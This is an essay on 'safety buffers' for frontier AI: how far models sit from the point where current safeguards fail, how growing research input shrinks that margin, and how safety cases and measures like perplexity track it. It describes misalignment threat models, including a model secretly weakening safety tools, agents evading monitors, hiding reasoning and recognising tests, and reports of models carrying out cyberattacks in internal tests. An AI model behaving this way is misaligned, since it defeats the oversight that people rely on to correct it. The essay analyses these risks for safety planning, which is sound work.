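# Safety buffers for frontier AI: forecasting how long current safeguards will hold as research input grows

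## What a safety buffer is and why growing research input wears it down

A safety buffer is the gap an AI developer keeps between the capabilities of its current models and the level at which its existing safety measures would no longer be adequate. The idea applies mainly to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because these models can improve faster than the measures that contain their risks. A model that passes today's safety tests will have a stronger successor within weeks or months. A new safety measure may take longer to design, build and test, and until it works, the developer relies on measures made for a weaker model.

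In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) describes a difficulty that recurs at each stage of AI development. Safety work takes time, and enough of it has to finish before the next generation of models arrives. Handing the work to AI systems speeds it up, but those systems need time too. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that spending more on risk prevention is not enough and that capabilities must advance more slowly. A buffer is a way of working out how much safety margin remains at developers' actual speed, without settling what the right speed is.

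### From one model to the next

A frontier developer's main input is compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI, divides the uses of compute into capability research, safety research and serving customers. Capability research includes training stronger models and running experiments to find better ways to train them.

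The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model. They collect and filter data, then run pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of chips process that data for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the model with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, and they alternate this with tests until the model behaves as specified. They then connect the model to other software, such as content filters and tools for acting on a computer, deploy the system internally, to customers or both, and continue to update it. These stages overlap, and since early 2025 a growing share of capability gains has come from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. A developer that tested only at the end of each big pre-training run would therefore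 miss much of the improvement.

Developers apply mitigations, which are measures that lower the risk from a model, at nearly every stage. They train models to refuse harmful requests and to pursue the goals their makers intend (alignment training). They also add filters, limit who may use the model, monitor what it does, and protect its weights, the learned numbers that anyone could copy to obtain the model. Developers layer these mitigations because each one can fail. For example, users can still sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

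Developers also need to know when their current mitigations will no longer be enough. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger mitigations. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Thresholds could also be based on training compute, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on risk itself, which is what matters but is very hard to estimate. Most developers use capabilities as a compromise.

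Nobody can run a full set of tests continuously, so a model could pass a capability threshold between two rounds of testing. An alert threshold guards against this by setting a lower test result that triggers closer assessment or a response. A policy template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, places "pre-hazard thresholds" ahead of the hazardous ones and attaches an early warning protocol. How far below the capability threshold to set the alert, and how often to test, depends on the case. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists considerations including planned increases in model size and how easily the developer could reverse a deployment.

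A safety framework is the published policy that combines these pieces. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of a good framework as a set of if-then pairs. If a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of mitigation strength must reach another, and if it cannot, work stops. The paper adds that the thresholds should include a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

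### The margin on a number line

An earlier essay, Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), illustrates the margin with two points on a line of increasing AI capability. The first is the developer's "capability frontier", the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. The second is the end of its "safety range", the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The developer's job is to keep the frontier inside the range.

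That range ends at the failure point, the capability level beyond which current mitigations no longer keep risk acceptable. This differs from a capability threshold, which a developer writes into its policy. The failure point depends on how well the mitigations work, who is trying to defeat them, and how much risk counts as acceptable. A developer with strong mitigations already running can pass a capability threshold while still well short of its failure point, and one that set its threshold too high can reach the failure point before the threshold triggers any warning. Different dangers can also have different failure points, and the range ends at the nearest one. For example, mitigations that hold against amateur weapon-makers may fail against a model that sabotages its own monitoring.

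Carlsmith's line has no units, and supplying them takes two quantities, research input and effective compute. Research input is the compute, human labour and AI labour that a developer spends on developing better models. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, so that better methods count as more compute. The adjustment matters because, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, improved algorithms gradually reduce the compute needed for any given capability. If a developer trains its next model with four times the compute and methods twice as efficient, effective compute rises eightfold, which is three doublings. These doublings are a measure of what the developer gets from its research input.

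The gross margin is the number of those doublings between today's model and the failure point. If today's model has effective compute $C_0$ and a model at the failure point would have $C_F$, then

$$G = \log_2\left(\frac{C_F}{C_0}\right).$$

The safety buffer $B$ is the part of the gross margin that the developer holds in reserve for measurement error, for progress between tests, and for the time needed to respond. What remains is the spare margin, $S = G - B$. Take an invented developer whose mitigations would fail for a model with 64 times today's effective compute, and which keeps four doublings in reserve:

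```
today               buffer begins               failure point
0         1         2         3         4         5         6
|---------|---------|---------|---------|---------|---------|
<-- spare margin --><------------ safety buffer ------------>
<---------------------- gross margin ----------------------->
              doublings of effective compute
```

Its gross margin is six doublings and its spare margin is two. The response has to start when the spare margin reaches zero. A negative spare margin means the response should already have begun, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Failure point, gross margin and spare margin are working terms, not industry ones, and no developer appears to publish figures for all three.

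### Why doublings and not months

Counting in doublings lets us add growth in chips and growth in efficiency, which we would otherwise have to multiply. More importantly, capability seems to follow ratios of compute more closely than absolute amounts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) bases Google DeepMind's safety strategy partly on the assumption of "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability rises fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort. As evidence, it cites an analysis by Ruan and colleagues in which the main factor behind models' scores on eight benchmarks rose smoothly across five orders of magnitude of compute, or about 17 doublings. It also cites work by Owen that extrapolated scores on broad benchmarks through a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. That is a respectable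 forecast, but the error is large for a tenfold increase, which is only 3.3 doublings and the sort of distance a buffer has to cover.

Progress on narrow abilities is less predictable. Shah and colleagues searched for tasks on which models had gone from chance-level performance to above 90% in one step of scaling. They found only a few, including a set of mathematical word problems and a test of reasoning about past decisions, both of which involved a roughly tenfold or larger increase in compute. They reasonably find this rarity reassuring. Some apparent jumps also come from scoring methods that give no credit for partial progress. But danger can be all-or-nothing in the same way, and a test of abilities like these run three doublings earlier might have shown nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore call for wider safety margins when progress is less predictable.

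Approximate continuity limits how sharply capability can rise as inputs grow, but Shah and colleagues assume no limit on how much it can rise in a month, because the inputs can themselves accelerate, especially when AI systems do some of the research. A margin of "eight months" is a number of doublings divided by a guess about pace, so it becomes wrong as soon as the pace changes. Developers have set buffers in both units, and they still need months because tests are scheduled by the calendar and lead time is measured in calendar time. Lead time is the time from deciding that a stronger mitigation is needed to having it working and tested.

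This is how growing research input wears a buffer down. Suppose the invented developer tests every three months and has a lead time of six months, and suppose effective compute doubles every three months. Then its research input grows, and the doubling time falls to a month and a half:

| Doublings of effective compute | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve for measurement error | 1 | 1 |
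| Progress between tests | 1 | 2 |
| Progress during the lead time | 2 | 4 |
| Safety buffer needed | 4 | 7 |
| Gross margin | 6 | 6 |
| Spare margin | 2 | −1 |

The model, mitigations and failure point are the same in both columns. The faster pace alone reduces the spare margin from two doublings to below zero. If the developer keeps a buffer of four doublings, it will look intact on the number line, but the lead time alone would use up all four. A developer that can shorten its lead time or test more often recovers some of that margin.

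### Where the comparison with engineering breaks down

Engineers have long kept margins like this. A bridge designer calculates the load at which the bridge's members would fail and keeps the expected traffic well below it. The ratio of the failure load to the expected load is the safety factor. A bridge with a safety factor of two could carry twice the expected load, which is a margin of one doubling.

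A bridge designer can calculate the load at which a bridge will fail, and can check the calculation by loading samples of the steel until they break. Nobody can do the equivalent for a frontier model, because its failure point lies at a level of capability that does not exist yet and depends on how future models and attackers will behave. Frontier AI also lacks the empirical data and well-understood failure modes that, as Frontier Model Forum notes, let aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, concerns safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI treats the rigour of aviation or nuclear power as a goal, but doubts that it is within easy reach, because each new level of capability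 brings new complexity.

Older industries also learned much of what they know from accidents. Stelling and colleagues point out that AI developers may not be able to learn this way, because a single failure could be irreversible, and that a model might conceal the ability being tested. The right-hand end of the number line is therefore uncertain, and the gross margin should be given as a range, such as four to eight doublings. A developer that wants to be safe across most of that range has to plan from its lower end.

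### From a measured margin to a projected one

A projected margin is a forecast of the spare margin at a future date. It has to account for new models getting closer to the failure point and for better mitigations moving that point further away. The failure point can also move closer without any change to the model, because existing mitigations can stop working when attackers learn new tricks or someone builds better software around the model.

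Both movements depend on the same supply of compute, but adding compute to one doesn't always mean taking it from the other. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a developer that wants more compute for safety research and can take it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers moves the failure point on the number line without changing when future capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research also slows the models' approach to that point, but it delays new capabilities and their benefits to customers.

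In the invented case, models will cover two doublings over the next six months at the original pace. If a new monitoring system moves the failure point out by one doubling in that time, and the buffer stays at four, the spare margin will fall from two to one. If the system is late, the margin will be zero. Both the pace and the gain from the new system are guesses, so a projected margin should be a range or a probability distribution.

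Making such a forecast and acting on it involves several tasks, and their order matters. The developer first states what current mitigations can withstand, because the forecast needs a failure point to measure towards. It then measures research input and the number of doublings that input produces. It uses this pace to size the buffer, and uses the buffer to project the spare margin forward. It then has to keep checking the projection against new tests, because a margin can shrink for months without any visible incident. Finally, someone has to decide whether to continue, pause or halt. Pausing means stopping specified work until a date or condition is met, and halting means stopping it with no resumption planned.

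## Stating what current mitigations can withstand

A developer can estimate its failure point without having a model that strong to test. It writes down why its current models are acceptably safe, then asks which of those reasons will stop holding first as models improve. This takes four steps:

1. List the severe harms that a model could cause or help someone else to cause.
2. List the mitigations against each harm.
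3. For each mitigation, write down what it depends on: what the model can and cannot do, who uses it, and what it has access to.
4. Find the first of these assumptions whose failure would leave the harm without adequate protection. The capability level at which it fails is the failure point for that harm.

The developer's overall failure point is the nearest one on the list.

Developers already do much of this. The Frontier Model Forum's report on mitigations describes how its members choose mitigations through threat modelling, which means working out who might cause a harm and how. When a model crosses a capability threshold, they apply the mitigations, test them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some organisations also use risk forecasts to plan when mitigations must be ready. But developers make that judgement only for the model they are assessing, and setting a safety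 margin requires an estimate of how much more capable a model could become before the remaining risk was no longer acceptable.

### What each mitigation depends on

The same report documents the known limits of common mitigations, and most of these limits can be rewritten as assumptions:

| Mitigation | What must be true of the model | What must be true of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training data | It cannot work out the missing knowledge from what remains | Nobody supplies that knowledge in a prompt or by further training |
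| Training the model to refuse | Its refusals extend to requests unlike those in training | Nobody outside the developer can retrain it |
| Filters on requests and answers | The filter can recognise its harmful answers | The harmful purpose is visible in what the filter checks |
| Monitoring its written reasoning | The reasoning reflects what it is really doing | Training has not rewarded it for hiding its reasoning |
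| Human review | People can follow its work | The volume is small enough for people to read |
| A sandbox, meaning a restricted computing environment | It cannot find a way out | Staff have set up the restrictions correctly |

Assumptions about the model become less reliable as capability rises, while assumptions about use can fail at any time, even without a new model, for example when a staff member grants network access. A developer therefore needs a separate list for each setting in which a model runs. A filter on customers' requests, for instance, does nothing about a model that misbehaves during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides its mitigations by setting. Sandboxes contain models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring apply when staff use them, and protections against large-scale misuse apply when customers do.

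Developers test mitigations both individually and together. According to the Frontier Model Forum, testing a filter alone shows precisely what it catches and what it wrongly blocks, while testing the whole system can reveal weaknesses that appear only when the parts interact. Testers can include internal safety teams, outside specialists and members of the public who earn rewards for reporting flaws.

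All of these tests show whether an assumption holds for today's model. To estimate when it will fail, the developer needs a trend, which it could get, for example, by having monitors built on progressively older models watch today's model. If a monitor built on a model three doublings behind still catches nearly everything, and one built on a model five doublings behind does not, today's monitor might last for another three or four doublings. This is weak evidence, because the next few doublings may bring abilities that the last few did not. For alignment training, the developer has even less evidence. Frontier Model Forum says the field lacks reliable methods for assessing how well such training works, which makes it hard to tell how well it will work in stronger systems.

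### A misuse example

Take again the invented developer from the previous section, whose failure point lies six doublings of effective compute above today's model. One harm on its list is that somebody without specialist training uses the model to make a biological weapon. Its mitigations are refusal training and a filter on answers, which together stop 99% of serious attempts. It estimates the yearly risk of a catastrophe as

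$$R(n) = A \times m \times p_0 \times 10^{n/4},$$

where $A$ is the number of serious attempts per year, $m$ is the share that get past the mitigations, $p_0$ is the chance that such an attempt leads to a catastrophe with today's model, and $n$ is the number of doublings since today. The last factor expresses a guess that this chance rises tenfold with every four doublings, as the model supplies more of what an amateur lacks.

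Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year, 1% get through, and $p_0$ is one in ten million. The risk today is then one in a million per year. If the developer accepts at most one in 10,000, it reaches its limit at eight doublings.

The refusals and the filter work as well at eight doublings as they do today, but the assumption that an occasional leaked answer does little harm no longer holds. A developer that tracked only the share of attempts it stopped would therefore see no change as it approached the point where its safeguards were no longer enough.

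The formula also gives the margin gained from better mitigations. Cutting the share of attempts that get through from 1% to 0.1% adds four doublings to the margin, while doubling the number of attempts removes about 1.2. The developer also has to test its mitigations together, because they may miss the same attempts. Suppose refusal training misses 10% of attempts and the filter, tested alone, also misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of attempts get through both. But if the requests that get past the refusals are also the hardest for the filter to catch, the filter might miss half of them. Then 5% get through, and the failure point moves from eight doublings to about five.

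The weakest number here is $p_0$, because nobody has good data on it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers and outside researchers have only begun to explore structured ways to estimate the remaining risk from tests of mitigations. The formula is more useful for finding which inputs matter than for calculating an exact answer.

### A misalignment example

Another harm on the developer's list can happen without a malicious user. A model that staff use to write code has picked up an unintended goal, and it secretly weakens the company's safety tools so that nobody can correct its successors. The mitigations are alignment training, an AI monitor that reads records of the model's work, and human review of the code it writes.

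The monitor depends on the model being unable to hide a second task inside legitimate work. METR (2026) has built a prototype test that measures how well monitors catch agents doing side tasks and how well agents evade detection. A monitor that reads the records afterwards also depends on the damage being reversible. Alignment training depends on tests of the model's behaviour, which are weak evidence if the model can recognise a test and behave well only then.

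Suppose the developer estimates that its monitor and reviewers will reliably catch hidden tasks for another four doublings. It also estimates that a model would need six more doublings before it could plan and carry out catastrophic sabotage, even with nobody watching. A model at five doublings could then get past the monitor but still couldn't cause the catastrophe. The failure point for this harm is therefore six doublings. The failure point for misuse is eight, so misalignment sets the overall limit.

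### Inability and mitigation

The two estimates in the misalignment example support different arguments for safety. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm even if nothing stood in its way. A mitigation argument is that the model might be able to cause the harm, but the developer's mitigations would stop it. Either one is enough if it is sound. For a given harm $h$, let $C_I$ be the effective compute at which a model becomes able to cause it, and let $C_M$ be the effective compute at which the mitigations no longer hold. The failure point for that harm is whichever is higher, and the overall failure point is the lowest across all harms:

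$$C_h = \max(C_I,\, C_M), \qquad C_F = \min_h C_h.$$

This treats both limits as sharp, although in practice a model becomes able to cause harm by degrees.

An argument that a model is safe because it can't cause harm (an inability argument) fails once the model becomes capable enough, and developers are investing in making models more capable. Better mitigations can't extend it. A mitigation argument can still hold for a much stronger model if the mitigation remains effective against the model or the person misusing it, and the developer can renew the argument by building a better mitigation. If a monitor improves as fast as the model it oversees, the argument could last indefinitely, though nobody has shown that monitors will keep up.

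METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show an inability argument weakening for one danger, that AI could automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk of this kind. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of staff who used the model, and METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed because of other evidence that the model could not do the work, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field.

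A month later, METR ran the stronger Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities with the tasks available. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

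A model can pass the hardest tests available while still being far from dangerous. Those tests then no longer show how far away it is, so the developer can't use them as evidence that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. The developer can write harder tests, but this takes time, and a stronger model may arrive before they are ready.

### METR's review of misalignment risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines both arguments. It covers models the company had by mid-July, including Model 2, an unreleased model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The section on misalignment rests on eight claims. One is an inability claim, that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning strong abilities to act undetected. Others are that severe misalignment is unlikely and that mitigations would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model were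 severely misaligned.

Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if it comes from misalignment that the company knows about or that appears only in some contexts. For misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, it claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely". The company rated the overall risk as low. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the rating had been "very low" in February and that Anthropic raised it because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, three of which had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

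METR published an assessment of this argument on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report as evidence, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

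Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was most likely right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

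Some of these doubts had been raised before. In its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) was mainly concerned that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, might weaken the alignment assessment. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be greater than Anthropic believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Sudden changes would make any estimate in doublings less reliable.

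If METR is right, the end of Anthropic's safety range depends mainly on $C_I$, the level at which its models become able to do the harm. Each doubling of effective compute then reduces the margin, and modest improvements in mitigation may not increase it. The invented developer is in the same position. Its monitor holds for four doublings, and inability protects it for six. A monitor that held for five would leave the failure point at six, while one that held for seven would move it to seven. The smaller improvement is still useful because the estimate of six could be wrong. If models became able to carry out the sabotage at four and a half doublings, only the better monitor would prevent it.

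A clean safety record is also almost no evidence of whether mitigations would stop a catastrophe if the model is incapable of causing one. An estimate of $C_M$ from public documents is likely to be too high if an outside reader would judge the monitoring to be stronger than METR judged it after reading the internal report.

### Safety cases and their expiry conditions

A developer can set out these assumptions in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties to a given context. A case made for one model, setting and set of mitigations does not automatically apply when any of these changes, so the developer can write down in advance when it stops applying.

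Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage is an early example of stating what current mitigations can withstand. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as well as future models within a specified scope. A model outside that scope would need a new argument.

The invented developer could write that its safety case lapses when any of the following happens:

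- a new model has more than two doublings of effective compute above today's
- the monitor catches fewer than 95% of hidden tasks in a test
- staff give the model a kind of access that the case does not cover
- somebody finds a serious flaw in the sandbox
- six months pass without a review

The capability limit equals the developer's spare margin of two doublings, so the buffer is still intact when the case lapses. The other conditions cover changes that can happen while effective compute stays the same. The date is included in case the developer has missed one of these changes.

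OpenAI's guidelines for training runs, published on September 28, 2026, contain conditions of this kind. In August, the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). OpenAI now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This extends the safety case to training, before there is a model to deploy.

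In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the journalist Bu (卜) describes what the documentation has to cover. For alignment training, the team checks its data and scoring and repairs faulty training tasks that would let the model earn rewards by cheating. It also tracks whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. For containment, the team secures both the sandbox and the research systems underneath, has specialists attack them continually, and keeps records of the model's actions that nobody can alter. For monitoring, it aims to catch every known kind of misbehaviour and sets a time limit for answering priority alerts.

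A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the run. When Bu wrote, OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice.

Two of the rules work as expiry conditions. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run. Both rules depend on someone or something noticing a problem, but a model can become too capable for its safety case without setting off an alert. A developer that wants to protect a safety margin therefore also needs a capability limit. The dissent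 report would be a good place to challenge that limit, since its writer has less reason than the training team to set it high.

### Whether anyone can make a convincing case

Alek Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubts that safety cases can be relied on this heavily. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), he criticises the proposal that a company should have to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and stop development if it fails. In his view, nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to show convincingly that a model with dangerous abilities is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements about long and confusing documents, under strong pressure to let development continue. He expects companies to carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

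He also objects that an industry standard for such cases would be hard to write, so auditors could treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. His second objection is that a safety case for deployment leaves out dangers that exist before deployment, such as the theft of an AI company's algorithms. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this second objection by covering training and the security of research systems. In the procedure above, theft would be another harm on the list. Westover also warns that a developer may need more distance to stop than it expects, which is a reason to act early.

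METR's October review supports Westover's main objection, which concerns models capable enough to be dangerous, for which inability arguments no longer work. The review found risk to be low mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet that capable, and it found the evidence for the rest of the argument badly lacking. No developer has yet convinced outside evaluators, with a mitigation argument alone, that the risk from a model able to cause a catastrophe is low.

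A safety case can be useful even when it is too weak to justify going ahead. If the invented developer writes that its monitor must catch 95% of hidden tasks, its staff know what to measure, and an outside evaluator can check whether they measured it. If the figure drops to 90%, the developer learns before anything goes wrong that it has lost a stated reason for thinking its model safe. Without the written assumption, it might treat the same result as just another disappointing test score. Westover would probably accept much of this, since he agrees that risk assessment matters for deciding how fast to go and wants a proper science of it. He objects to using today's assessments as permission to continue.

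That is a good reason to keep the two uses apart. A decision to deploy a dangerous model requires a case strong enough to withstand hostile scrutiny, and on current evidence Westover is right that nobody can supply one. Anyone estimating a margin needs a list of assumptions, a test for each, and an agreed response when one fails. If a developer records the failures but doesn't act on them, it has produced the stamp of approval that Westover fears.

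With this method, a developer cannot monitor an assumption it never wrote down. Anthropic acknowledges the problem by making the sufficiency of its threat modelling one of the eight claims in its August report, so that reviewers can challenge it like any other. Omissions mostly make the margin look larger than it is. A developer is unlikely to forget its own mitigations, but it can easily overlook a harm, and adding a harm to the list can only leave the failure point where it is or bring it closer.

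## Measuring research input and the progress it buys

To plan, a developer needs to know both where the failure point lies and how fast its models are approaching it. That speed depends on four inputs. Training compute is used to train the model, and experiment compute is used to run the many smaller trials that show researchers which changes are worth making. Human researchers choose ideas and interpret results, and AI labour, meaning AI systems that write code, run experiments or propose ideas, increasingly works alongside them. AI labour also needs chips, so if a developer's chip supply is fixed, running more AI researchers leaves less compute for experiments.

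### From inputs to effective compute

Training compute raises capability directly. The other inputs act mainly by raising algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that efficiency:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = A \times C.$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent on training, and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency relative to a fixed set of older methods. If the older methods would have needed four times as much compute to produce an equally capable model, $A$ is 4. Because the two factors multiply, their doublings add. If training compute doubles every $T_C$ months and efficiency doubles every $T_A$ months, effective compute doubles every $T$ months, where

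$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{1}{T_C} + \frac{1}{T_A}.$$

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a recent estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Suppose the hypothetical developer improves its methods at that rate and doubles its training compute every nine months. After nine months it has twice the compute and four times the efficiency, so its effective compute has risen eightfold, or doubled every three months, which is the pace at which the developer started.

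In the first section its doubling time then fell to a month and a half. To see what could cause this, we need a rule for turning research input into better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

$$\text{rate of software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labour, human and AI together, and $K$ is the compute available for research. If the invented developer triples its labour and doubles its research compute, software progress speeds up by a factor of about 2.5. Efficiency then doubles every 1.8 months, and effective compute every 1.5, although training compute is growing no faster than before. A developer that tracked only the size of its training runs would miss the change completely.

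The exponents are a modelling choice, and $A$ is more complicated than the notation suggests. Chan and colleagues point out that the gains from some improvements depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute and fairly small ones at low compute. A developer that tests a new method on small models may therefore misjudge how much it will help a large one.

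### How much of the research AI does

A developer can read its compute and headcount from its own accounts, but AI labour is harder to measure. Chan and colleagues try to measure it in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces. They estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens per run, with runs lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. This figure applies only if AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, which they have not yet done. At present, the quality of AI labour limits research much more than its quantity does.

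Developers have mostly reported what share of the work AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic says AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic also reported that the share of research and development work its AI systems completed on their own, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, based on ratings from its own models. OpenAI gives no percentage in the statement Chan and colleagues quote, but says that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance and that agents able to run code help to train, evaluate and secure future models. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

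A share of work is not a speed-up. If AI takes over a share $s$ of a fixed set of tasks and does them $k$ times as fast as people would, the whole set gets done faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}.$$

If AI does 26% of the work instantly, the factor is 1/0.74, or about 1.35. By Greenblatt's formula, 35% more labour speeds up software progress by about 18% when research compute is fixed. A third of the invented developer's doublings come from growth in training compute, which has not sped up, so effective compute grows only about 12% faster.

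The true effect could be smaller or larger, ranging from almost no acceleration to a good deal of it. Some of the AI's 26% may be work that nobody would have done by hand, such as a tenth variation on an experiment, and people have to spend time checking its output. But AI may also help people with the 74% that they still lead.

Lines of code are also an imperfect measure of research progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that this does not mean eight times the research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that coding agents alone have still more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him, and the condition is hard to meet because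 code now takes so little effort to write that there is less reason to keep it short.

People's own estimates of how much faster they work do not establish how much AI speeds up research. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median estimates of the change in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Measured effects have been smaller still. Experiments by METR (2026) found that open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks with early-2025 AI. In a later round, developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by late 2025. The gain could be much larger for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment, which are the most similar to those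 at a frontier company.

### Yardsticks for the models themselves

Because measures of research input are hard to convert into measures of progress, a developer also needs to measure the resulting models. Effective compute is a natural unit, but nobody can measure it directly. Estimating $A$ requires comparing the model with older ones on some measure of performance, and the estimate depends on the measure chosen.

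Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at each of $N$ places, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity in November as a common measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. He argues that modern AI mostly harnesses intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of text, so the measure should track the predictor's quality. He also published OpenAI's scores, although they help competitors see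 where the company stands.

Perplexity has an advantage over raw compute because it reflects better methods as well as bigger training runs, but it covers only pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. By his reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A developer that measured its margin in perplexity alone would have recorded almost no change over that period. After GPT-5.2, scores improved sharply up to GPT-6.2.

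The scores are also hard to compare between companies. Developers split text into tokens in different ways, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Developers also use different training data and test texts. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that even OpenAI's own series may not correct for a change of token scheme after GPT-4, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief scientific officer, Jared Kaplan, was hesitant for other reasons. He argued that perplexity does not track a model's full range of abilities well, that developers can game it, and that limits based on it could push them towards post-training. The last point matters most for a safety buffer, because developers could use up the margin through post-training, which a limit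 on perplexity wouldn't measure.

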